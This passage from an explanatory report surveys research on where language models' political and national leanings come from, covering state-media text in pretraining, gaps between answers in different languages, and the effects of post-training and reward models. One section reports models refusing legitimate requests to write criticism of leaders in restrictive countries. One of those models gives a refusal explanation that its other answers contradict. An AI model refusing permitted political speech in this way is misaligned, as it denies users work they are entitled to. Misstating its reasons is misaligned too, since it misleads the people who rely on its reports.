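The general web text and the unscripted news serve as controls. The first measures how much Chinese text of any kind changes the model's answers, and the second measures how much Chinese reporting on similar subjects changes them. If scripted articles have a larger effect than both, neither the language nor the subject is enough to explain it.

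The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example was a passage of at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 examples contain at most about 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. Each copy then had the same short post-training in English so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

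After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new version won almost 80% of these comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. It would have won about half if the added text had made no difference. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

For example, the original model and the version trained on general web text answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news also answered no and called China a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

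The versions differed less clearly on other questions. All of the versions, including the original, described China's local elections as at least somewhat fair, and the one trained on general web text wrongly said that China has a multi-party system. The 80% figure is the share of answers that were more favourable than the original model's, so a slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a complete reversal. When GPT-4o instead judged each answer on its own, scripted news again had the largest effect.

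The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It also appeared in languages that share written characters with Chinese, especially Japanese. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and reached the same conclusions.

Two features of the experiment probably make the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. First, the Chinese documents came at the end of pretraining, and the researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that models are more influenced by documents they were trained on recently. Second, the short post-training was almost entirely in English. When the researchers translated it into Chinese, all three sets of documents had a smaller effect, which suggests that a developer's post-training in a language can partly mask what a model learned from the web.

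A third feature works in the opposite direction, because the unscripted articles also came from newspapers under state control. The gap between scripted and unscripted news therefore measures only the effect of the script, not other kinds of state control. However, some of the gap may come from differences in subject, since the articles were matched on topic categories as broad as "local politics".

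### The same question in Chinese and in English

Based on the Llama experiment, the researchers expected that if Chinese state media had also influenced commercial models, their answers about China would be more favourable in Chinese than in English. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, including whether Xi Jinping is a good leader and whether the National People's Congress represents the people. They then translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the judges could not tell which language each answer was originally in.

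Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more favourable to the leader, institution or country in the question. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. The questions about other countries served as a control, because a model might write more positively in Chinese about everything.

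The researchers repeated the test with more questions and used language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one in the following shares of comparisons about China:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 |

The larger model from each company showed the larger gap. Correcting the judges' choices with human labels barely changed the results. Lim and Röttger's free-writing test, described earlier, showed a shift in the same direction with different models and a different grader, so the pattern doesn't depend on one set of questions.

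The difference can be a matter of emphasis. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. A user who reads only one answer has no reason to suspect that the other is different.

Researchers tend to ask blunter questions than users do, so Waight and colleagues also used 822 real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mention Xi or the Communist Party. Every commercial model was again more favourable in Chinese.

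The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such requests, 46 asked the chatbot to write something, often for school or work. Any slant in those texts could also reach people who never used the chatbot. Another 29 asked for information or an opinion. One user asked how to evaluate Li Keqiang, a former premier.

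### Press freedom in 37 countries

China is an extreme case, with a huge population online and one of the most tightly controlled media systems in the world. To see whether the pattern holds elsewhere, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that text in the language comes mostly from one media system. This rule excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, which many countries use.

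The researchers asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. They used a language model to judge which answer was more favourable. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 to 100, with higher scores for freer media.

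Compared with their answers in English, the models' answers in a country's national language were more favourable to that country when it had less press freedom. For the countries with the most press freedom, such as Norway and Denmark, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and generally held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language instead of English.

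A correlation between countries can have many causes. Countries with little press freedom are often poorer and have less text online, and models may write blander or more positive answers in languages they know less well. If this explained the correlation, answers about the United States should also be more favourable in those languages. The researchers generally found no such pattern, but they did find that answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries.

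English is also a better point of comparison for some countries than for others. India is in the index's lowest category, and the researchers compared answers in Hindi and English. Indian journalists and academics often write in English, so the difference may partly reflect which Indians write in which language.

Because the models in these tests were one to three years old when the article appeared, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test and the comparisons between languages with current models and reported the results on the project's website. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) with the extra favourability of answers in the national language. Every current model still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models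 in both languages, though its developer's post-training may be part of the reason.

The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. Larger models memorise more of everything, so this increase doesn't show that their training data contain more state media. The newer models still completed official phrases at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text. The researchers have not repeated the pretraining experiment with a current commercial model, so the direct evidence that official text causes the shift still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

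### Could ordinary writing explain the pattern?

People may write more kindly about their own country. A model would then learn a friendlier view of China from Chinese text even if the government had never scripted an article. Waight and colleagues describe separating the influence of patriotism from that of government scripting as their main task. Their evidence makes it unlikely that patriotism explains the whole pattern, but it may explain part of it.

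The models' answers about the freest countries are no friendlier in those countries' languages than in English. If patriotic writing alone caused the gap seen elsewhere, it should appear there too, since Danes and Norwegians presumably also write more kindly about their countries than foreigners do. Patriotism also doesn't easily explain why several models were more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. Chinese state media might explain that, since both countries are China's partners, although ordinary Chinese writers may also sympathise with them.

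The Llama experiment offers the most direct comparison because all the added text was in Chinese. Scripted news made the model more favourable to China than unscripted news on similar subjects or general web text did. But general web text also made the model more favourable to China, so part of the shift can happen without scripted news.

That part is hard to interpret because nobody has a sample of Chinese web text from an uncensored mainland internet. The researchers removed pages that resembled official articles, but they couldn't restore the critical pages that censors had deleted or that people had been afraid to write. Even ordinary Chinese text may therefore reflect state control. Training one model on text from mainland China and another on Chinese text from Taiwan or from emigrants would help separate the influence of the language from that of the government, although the writers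 in these groups also differ in other ways.

The researchers acknowledge that they measured only some of the direct ways the Chinese government shapes the news and almost none of the indirect ones. They also had no commercial model trained without state-controlled text for comparison. They accept that each study's results could have other explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that media control best explains all six studies together.

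That conclusion about the direction of the influence is reasonable, because official wording is common in Chinese political text, commercial models have very probably learned some of it, and adding it to a model's training data can make the answers more favourable. It is unknown how much of the gap in any commercial model comes from state media, because the 75.3% result combines the effects of scripts, censorship, ordinary opinion and whatever the developer did in post-training.

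State-controlled media can influence chatbots even if governments don't intend it to. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, ABC News reports, but they worry that governments will now have a reason to try. Text from harmless institutions may affect models in the same way. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, the researchers found strong signs that public health text also shapes answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

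Matching answers in the two languages would not rule out influence from state media. A company could translate every question into English before its model answers, which would make the answers agree even though the model might still have learned from the same media.

### Refusals to criticise restrictive leaders

A government's control of speech could also affect users abroad if models decline to write criticism of that government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) measures how often models do this. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, using money Meta placed in a trust. In March 2026, it tested ten models from six companies, including one from Meta.

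The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It asked each model for a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution, a limerick mocking them, yes-or-no opinions, and texts about violence. All the prompts were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where this kind of criticism is legal.

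The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. A statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models, places and targets put the odds of a refusal 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, which is unsurprising with only ten places. The models also varied a great deal:

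| Model | Refusals, permissive places (%) | Refusals, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet wrote all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but refused all five requests about each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. In one refusal, about Turkey's president, it wrote that its policy "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which its other answers contradict. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

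These refusals could come from pro-government training text, from rules and examples in post-training, or from both. The answers to the opinion questions are evidence against the simple explanation that the models learned to favor these governments. When the models answered yes or no, they were less likely to recommend supporting the authorities in restrictive places than in permissive ones. They were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the authorities there, but this seems to be mostly because protesting is dangerous. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. DeepSeek's models were an exception on China, as they never answered that there were good reasons to protest against its authorities.

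Differences between models also suggest that post-training matters. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Google probably trained both on much of the same web text, so the difference more likely comes from later training. The use of English is also relevant, because in the research on state media the pro-government shift appeared mainly in the national language.

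However, a refusal rule can produce unequal results without naming any country. Suppose a developer uses post-training to teach a model to avoid putting people in danger. The model has already learned in pretraining that criticising the Thai king is a crime, so it applies the rule to Thailand and not to Britain. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals fit this account, since almost all of those about the monarchs of Thailand and Cambodia mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting royalty.

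Local law can't explain every case. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, draws the "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries. But Taiwan protects free speech, and the models still refused requests about it more often than requests about one of the five restrictive places. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer requested about Turkey's president, although Turkey enforces laws that restrict speech. The models may have learned which subjects people treat as sensitive, and these only partly overlap with what is illegal.

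The Board's table on Taiwan shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of requests, but the accompanying text says the model never refused. The rows for several companies seem to be in the wrong order, though Claude Sonnet's figures agree with the rest of the results.

The Board's definition of a refusal also makes the cause harder to find. The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral, and a limerick if it contained no criticism. A model that had absorbed a pro-government view could therefore receive the same score as one that had learned to say "I can't help with that." Reporting these two outcomes separately would have shown how often the models wrote something flattering when users asked for criticism.

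The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause, but suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of the differences and that post-training is the more likely explanation for the consistent ones. The evidence supports that view, and the refusals add little evidence that state media shape the opinions a model expresses. Llama 4 and DeepSeek's models have public weights, so researchers could test the explanation more directly by comparing the base models with the chat models made from them.

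## Separating the effect of web text from the effect of the developer's later training

Testing only a finished chat model can't show whether a political lean came from pretraining or post-training. If the developer has also released the base model, a tester can put the same questions to both. A lean that appears in both models probably comes from pretraining, and one that appears only in the chat model probably comes from post-training, unless the base model already had it and the test failed to detect it.

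That exception is a serious problem in practice, because base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions. A base model asked which of two countries was in the right may write more questions, as if the prompt came from an exam. Testers get around this by showing it a few worked examples first, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters instead of having it write an answer. With either method, a difference in scores can mean that the test suits one model better than the other.

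### Seven pairs of models judge international disputes

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (May 2026), Bladon and Bent made this comparison for seven pairs of models. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral in France, and Meta and Google in the United States) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu). The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries, filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, and gave the models the scenarios in English, French and Chinese. In one scenario, a military aircraft is shot down in another country's airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether it entered by mistake.

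Each kind of scenario had versions with the roles swapped, so that neither country was always the aggressor, and the researchers also reversed the order of the names. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should switch its answer between these questions, while one that tends to pick the letter A will give the same answer to both. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the answers switched for at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. The direction of the results was the same under a looser rule that kept 75 scenarios.

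The score is the log-odds of choosing China:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

P is the probability that the model gives to each answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means that both answers are equally probable, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 in English, statistically indistinguishable from 0. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour, which is equivalent to choosing China 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for these odds is between about 8 to 1 and about 43 to 1. The score rose by 3.06 from the base version to the chat version, which multiplies the odds by about 21. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the chat version's odds rather than the change in odds.

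The other Chinese models changed much less:

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. So six of the seven developers' models shifted towards their developer's side, if opposing China counts as a Western company's side. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

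Qwen's preference for China was as strong in routine disputes about trade or borders as in those about sovereignty or nuclear programmes. It was strongest when China's opponent was Japan (+4.39) or the United States (+4.34) and weakest against Indonesia (+0.78). Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Since a name is enough to trigger the preference, it can't depend only on facts about real countries.

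### Does post-training create the preference?

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, and they have good evidence for this in Qwen. The base model put more than 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so the test worked on it. It showed no preference for China, even though it was trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

The evidence across companies is weaker. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A second test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032, but it also uses only seven observations. One of these, GLM, is doubtful because its base model already had strong preferences between countries and post-training weakened them, the reverse of what happened in the other six pairs. Bladon and Bent suspect that the "base"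 model Zhipu released had already learned from instruction data. Without GLM, the count is five of six, and a split that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time.

The base models aren't quite neutral either. Apart from GLM, their scores range from −0.73 to −0.15, and −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. All six would fall below zero by chance only about 1.6% of the time if the models were independent and each score were equally likely to be positive or negative. The models aren't fully independent, because developers use many of the same web pages, but a small lean that comes from shared pages would still be an effect of pretraining. All seven base models were also more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. The language gap therefore seems to exist before post-training, and the researchers found no significant evidence that post-training widens it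 (p = 0.66). That fits the Llama experiment with scripted news, although the Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and the style alone could have led the models to draw on official text.

Mistral's chat model is a poor example of a model favouring its developer's country. It was against France in English (−1.46) and slightly in favour of France in French (+0.45), which Bladon and Bent present as the developer's language bringing out a preference for the developer's country. But in their table, five of the other six chat models also favoured France when prompted in French, and Google's Gemma did so more strongly than Mistral's model (+0.57). In English, Mistral's model put only 9% of its probability on the two answer letters, so its English score describes a small part of what it might have written.

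The way a model begins its answers can distort the scores too. GLM's chat model always starts with a line break and Yi's often starts with a bracket, so a test that checks for a letter in the first position misses most of their answers. Before the researchers corrected for this, Yi seemed to have moved towards China. When the chat models had to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen chose China about as often as its opponent, partly because it tended to pick whichever country was option B. Its probabilities at the moment of choosing still favoured China, but by about 2.3 to 1 instead of 18 to 1. A user who reads Qwen's explanations would therefore see a much weaker preference than the main result suggests.

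All the models have between 7 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese companies are likely to intervene most. The paper's title overstates its results. Post-training also consists largely of data, much of it written by other models. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which step of post-training matters, or whether any company intended the result.

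### A preference for Japan

A model can also favour a country by choosing it as an example. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as which traditional dances exist or what values shape family life, and translated them into 23 other languages. The questions named no country, and the model was prompted to choose a place itself. Another model then listed the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy in a check of 264 answers.

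The eight chat models in the main test chose a country where the language of the question is official in 43% to 78% of their answers, depending on the model. Among the remaining answers, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for the eighth. A tester who expected only a Western bias would have missed the preference for Japan.

To find out when in training the focus on Japan appears, the researchers gave the English questions to eight base models and their chat versions. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 in the base models to 341 in the chat versions, and mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343. But the base models failed to name a usable country in 243 cases, compared with 13 for the chat versions. Among the questions that did get a usable country, Japan's share rose from about 14% to 26%, while the United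 States' share stayed almost level, at 28% and 26%. Post-training therefore seems to have raised Japan's share without raising that of the United States.

The Olmo models can be examined more closely because the Allen Institute also released versions whose only later training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows mentions of Japan per 100 questions for which the model named a usable country.

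| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5 | 37 | 34 |

In all four cases, most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The base models needed a different prompt that included worked examples, but the preference largely remained when the researchers gave that prompt to three of the finished models. The comparison covers only English.

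Fernandez de Landa and colleagues don't identify what in the example answers causes this. One untested explanation is that developers pass the preference on by training new models on older models' answers. For instance, Olmo 3's examples include many ChatGPT conversations, so if ChatGPT often mentions Japan, Olmo 3 would learn to do the same.

The researchers conclude that post-training makes models more alike wherever they come from, but their counts suggest that mentions of China are an exception. Post-training reduced these mentions in all five Western models but raised them in all three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 32 to 310 in the smallest. This agrees with Bladon and Bent's result for the same model family, although the two tests were very different. More mentions don't show approval, though, since a model can mention a country's dances without taking its side in a dispute.

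### Do models share their creators' views?

Researchers without access to base models can still compare developers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, simply asked 19 models to tell the user about each of 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated, on a five-point scale, how positive the writer of the description was about the person. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

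Western models gave relatively positive descriptions of figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it can't separate their effects.

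Comparisons between models from the same country, prompted in the same language, are more informative. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Alibaba's model was closer to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's to China and Russia. Neither the prompt language nor the developer's country can explain these differences, so they more likely come from the companies' choices. But those choices include pretraining text as well as post-training, so the comparisons don't separate the two effects, and Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes.

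The study also didn't measure what the creators believe. Its title is based on a resemblance between the models' descriptions and the views that people commonly attribute to these companies and countries. Another weakness is that each model graded its own descriptions, so a model that treats praise of a leader as ordinary may rate that praise as neutral.

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found only limited favouritism. In March 2025, they had four models rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest country ratings. Mistral, the French model, didn't rate Macron higher than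 the others did. Grok was very positive about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whom Elon Musk was criticising at the time.

Whether DeepSeek favours its home country therefore depends on the comparison, because it favours Xi more than other models do but doesn't favour him over other leaders. Chang and colleagues suggest that the high ratings for Western leaders come from the training data, and that "guardrails", the rules a developer adds, may account for some of the rest. As evidence, they quote the text DeepSeek generates before its final answer, which describes Xi as a highly sensitive topic and includes a plan to avoid commentary on domestic policies. This suggests that the model has learned to treat questions about Xi differently, but it doesn't prove that the company wrote such a rule, because a model can also learn to produce cautious text from examples.

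Differences between developers may also be small compared with differences between languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from nine developers write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, topic and language, they measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two kinds. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this position, and the choice of model for 12%. The average pattern of any ten models predicted that of the eleventh fairly well (a correlation of 0.61), which suggests a common source such as shared web text.

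This is a larger advantage for language than Lim and Röttger found, perhaps partly because of the measure. If a developer's training made all of a model's writing about immigration more favourable, the passages for and against would shift along with the neutral ones, and the score might hardly change. All the models also received the same translated phrases, so the shared pattern may partly reflect the translations. The systematic variation is only 12% of the total. The other 88% comes from differences between passages written by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the requests were worded differently.

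### Example answers, ratings and raters

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them along the way to see which part of post-training might change a model's views. Their 550 questions covered 11 topics and included whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral.

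The choice of example answers made a large difference. After training on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. On the topics tested, 72% of the WildChat examples the researchers sampled were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer can change a model's stance on immigration without trying to.

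Preference tuning on two popular datasets changed the models less. One method still raised support on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues go too far in calling the change minimal. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the better and worse answers in a pair usually differ in style or length and seldom in the position they take. When the researchers built pairs in which one answer supported a policy and the other opposed it, some preference-tuning methods moved the models' positions much further.

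*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) also shows that the content of the preference pairs matters more than the name of the training step. The chat version of Olmo 3.1 developed a preference for harmless options during preference tuning, not during supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through the same steps but never developed this preference. The pairs for the chat version compared ways of answering users, while those for the reasoning version compared the quality of the reasoning.

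This also limits how much the raters' backgrounds can matter. If both answers to a question about abortion take the same position, a rater in Texas and a rater in Sweden who disagree about it can't pass that disagreement on to the model by choosing between them. Their disagreement can affect the model only if the answers differ on that point and the developer either keeps their ratings separate or draws most of the ratings from one group.

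PRISM, a 2024 dataset, was an early attempt to involve a wider range of people. It contains about 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries, and Bhatia and colleagues took their test questions from it. Many widely used preference datasets contain answers that models wrote and other models scored, so human raters may have little influence, whatever their nationality.

Research on whether background predicts ratings is divided. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a study by Huang and Yang, which found that Americans and Indians differed on whether one statement follows from another when the subject is cultural. It also cites Orlikowski and colleagues, who concluded that raters' social characteristics could not explain how they labelled toxic content. The 2026 paper used a different method on the same toxicity data and reached the opposite conclusion.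 Part of the difficulty may be that people within one age group or country disagree a great deal. None of these studies tested how the ratings affected a finished chat model, so they can't show that replacing Kenyan raters with American ones would change its politics.

Different base models trained on the same ratings can produce different results. A reward model learns from raters' choices to score answers, and a developer can use the scores to train a chat model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and compared the scores each reward model gave to all possible replies. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those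 built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way.

To check whether the rating data caused the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both model families with identical data and settings. The difference reappeared and was surprisingly durable. The experiment used one-word replies, which are very different from a discussion of tax policy. But only the starting model varied, so the result is good evidence that views from earlier training can persist after training on raters' judgments.

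### Why the studies disagree about the stage

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models for social stereotypes by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7% of pretraining and stayed largely stable through post-training. The preference was stronger for pairs of words that often occur together in the training text.

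Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers have to intervene during pretraining, which seems to contradict Bladon and Bent. The two may be compatible, because the probability a model assigns to a sentence shows which associations it has learned, while its answer to a question also depends on what it has learned to say to users. Post-training can change the answers a great deal and leave the probabilities almost unchanged. A model could keep an association between immigrants and crime without expressing it in its answers.

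Party-political lean, national favouritism and cultural reference also seem to have different main sources. The direction of party-political lean probably comes largely from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found left-leaning majorities in all the pretraining data they examined, and Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on each issue. However, Olmo 3's post-training data lean left even more strongly. Because both stages push in the same direction, a correlation can't show how much each contributes. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that post-training strongly influences how often the model takes a side at all.

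National favouritism seems to have two parts. The base models Bladon and Bent tested already gave different answers in different languages, a gap that scripted news can produce. Qwen's chat model also showed a strong national preference within a single language, which appeared only after post-training. It is uncertain whether this holds for other companies, because no other Chinese model in the study came close to Qwen's score.

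Cultural reference has the clearest link to post-training, since Japan's share of references rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in every Olmo model tested. Pretraining may still affect how many countries a model can draw on. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84).

These conclusions are provisional because researchers have mostly tested each type of bias in a different way. If they measured party-political lean by sentence probabilities and stereotypes by open-ended answers, the apparent sources of the two biases might be reversed.

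### The experiment that would decide it

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a design that can separate these effects, called cross-tuning, and applies it to 32 cognitive biases of the kind psychologists find in human decisions. It takes two base models and two sets of post-training examples and trains every combination, which gives four chat models. Pretraining is the main source of a bias if the models with the same base resemble each other most, and post-training is the main source if the models with the same examples do. A mixed result would mean that both matter or they interact.

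Qwen and Olmo are the obvious candidates for an experiment on national favouritism. Outsiders lack Alibaba's post-training data, but they could run half of the experiment by training Qwen's base model on the public examples and preference pairs made for Olmo. If the resulting chat model favoured China at anything like 18 to 1, Alibaba's post-training would not be necessary to produce the preference, which must have been latent in the base model. If the model stayed near neutral, Bladon and Bent's explanation would be much stronger. Testing the model after each training stage would show whether the examples or the preference pairs were responsible.

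Researchers could test for party-political lean without pretraining two large models from scratch. Yahia and colleagues used a public set of 25 models, each with a billion weights, that differ only in their pretraining data. Researchers could count the left- and right-leaning documents in each corpus, post-train two copies of every model in two different ways, and ask all 50 resulting models the same questions on immigration or welfare. They would also need to repeat the training with different random starting points. In ten models that differed only in their starting points, Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores varied by only 4 percentage points overall, but by 19 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. A difference that large on a single political issue could therefore be an accident of one training run.

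## Writing documentation that would make a bias visible

Researchers could follow Olmo 3's opinions from one training stage to the next because the Allen Institute released the data and the models from each stage. For most chat models, outsiders have only what the developer writes about them. A statement such as "trained on public web text in over 100 languages" is too vague to help anyone predict a model's political lean or explain one found in testing.

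### What the record needs to contain

| Subject | Details to record | What they help an outsider predict or explain |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Share of tokens at each training stage | Where the model knows little |
| Countries | Where the publishers are, and how much text has no known origin | Whose English, Arabic or Spanish the model learned |
| Sources | Shares for news, forums, government sites and so on, and the largest single sources | Whether one organisation dominates |
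| Dates | When people wrote the text, as well as when a crawler copied it | Outdated opinions |
| Filters | Share of each language, dialect and subject removed | Groups missing from the text |
| People | Who wrote and rated answers, where they live, and their instructions | Positions learned in post-training |
| Other models | Which models wrote or scored training answers | Habits copied from an older model |
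| Rules | Written principles, rating guidelines and system prompts, with dates | Refusals, neutrality and sudden changes |
| Tests | Results by language, population and topic, with the exact questions | Whether the predictions are correct |

Developers should calculate figures on training data for political text as well as for the whole corpus, because the two can differ greatly, as they did when Waight and colleagues searched for official Chinese wording. They should also calculate figures separately for each training stage, since Ceron and colleagues found a much stronger left lean in Olmo 3's example answers than in its pretraining text.

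Documentation of a filter needs counts from before and after filtering, since nobody can tell from a finished corpus what is missing. Dodge and colleagues had to rebuild C4 without its word filter to find out whose pages the filter had deleted.

A list of raters' nationalities can mislead on its own, because the raters' politics hardly matter when both answers in a pair take the same position. The record should therefore state how many pairs on political subjects contain answers that take different positions, and who chose between those answers.

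Developers often leave the influence of other models out of their documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) calls this a "hidden heritage problem". A company that builds a product on a downloaded model can't tell whether the model's way of refusing or framing a question came from its developer or from an older model whose answers it learned to imitate. The same omission makes it hard to find out why so many chat models mention Japan.

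### Two corpora with the same list of languages

Two invented corpora show how much a short description can leave out. Both contain text in Veltish, an invented language spoken in only one country, Veltia. In each, 4% of the Veltish text is about politics.

| Field | Corpus A | Corpus B | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 20 | The same 20 | None |
| Total size | 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | None |
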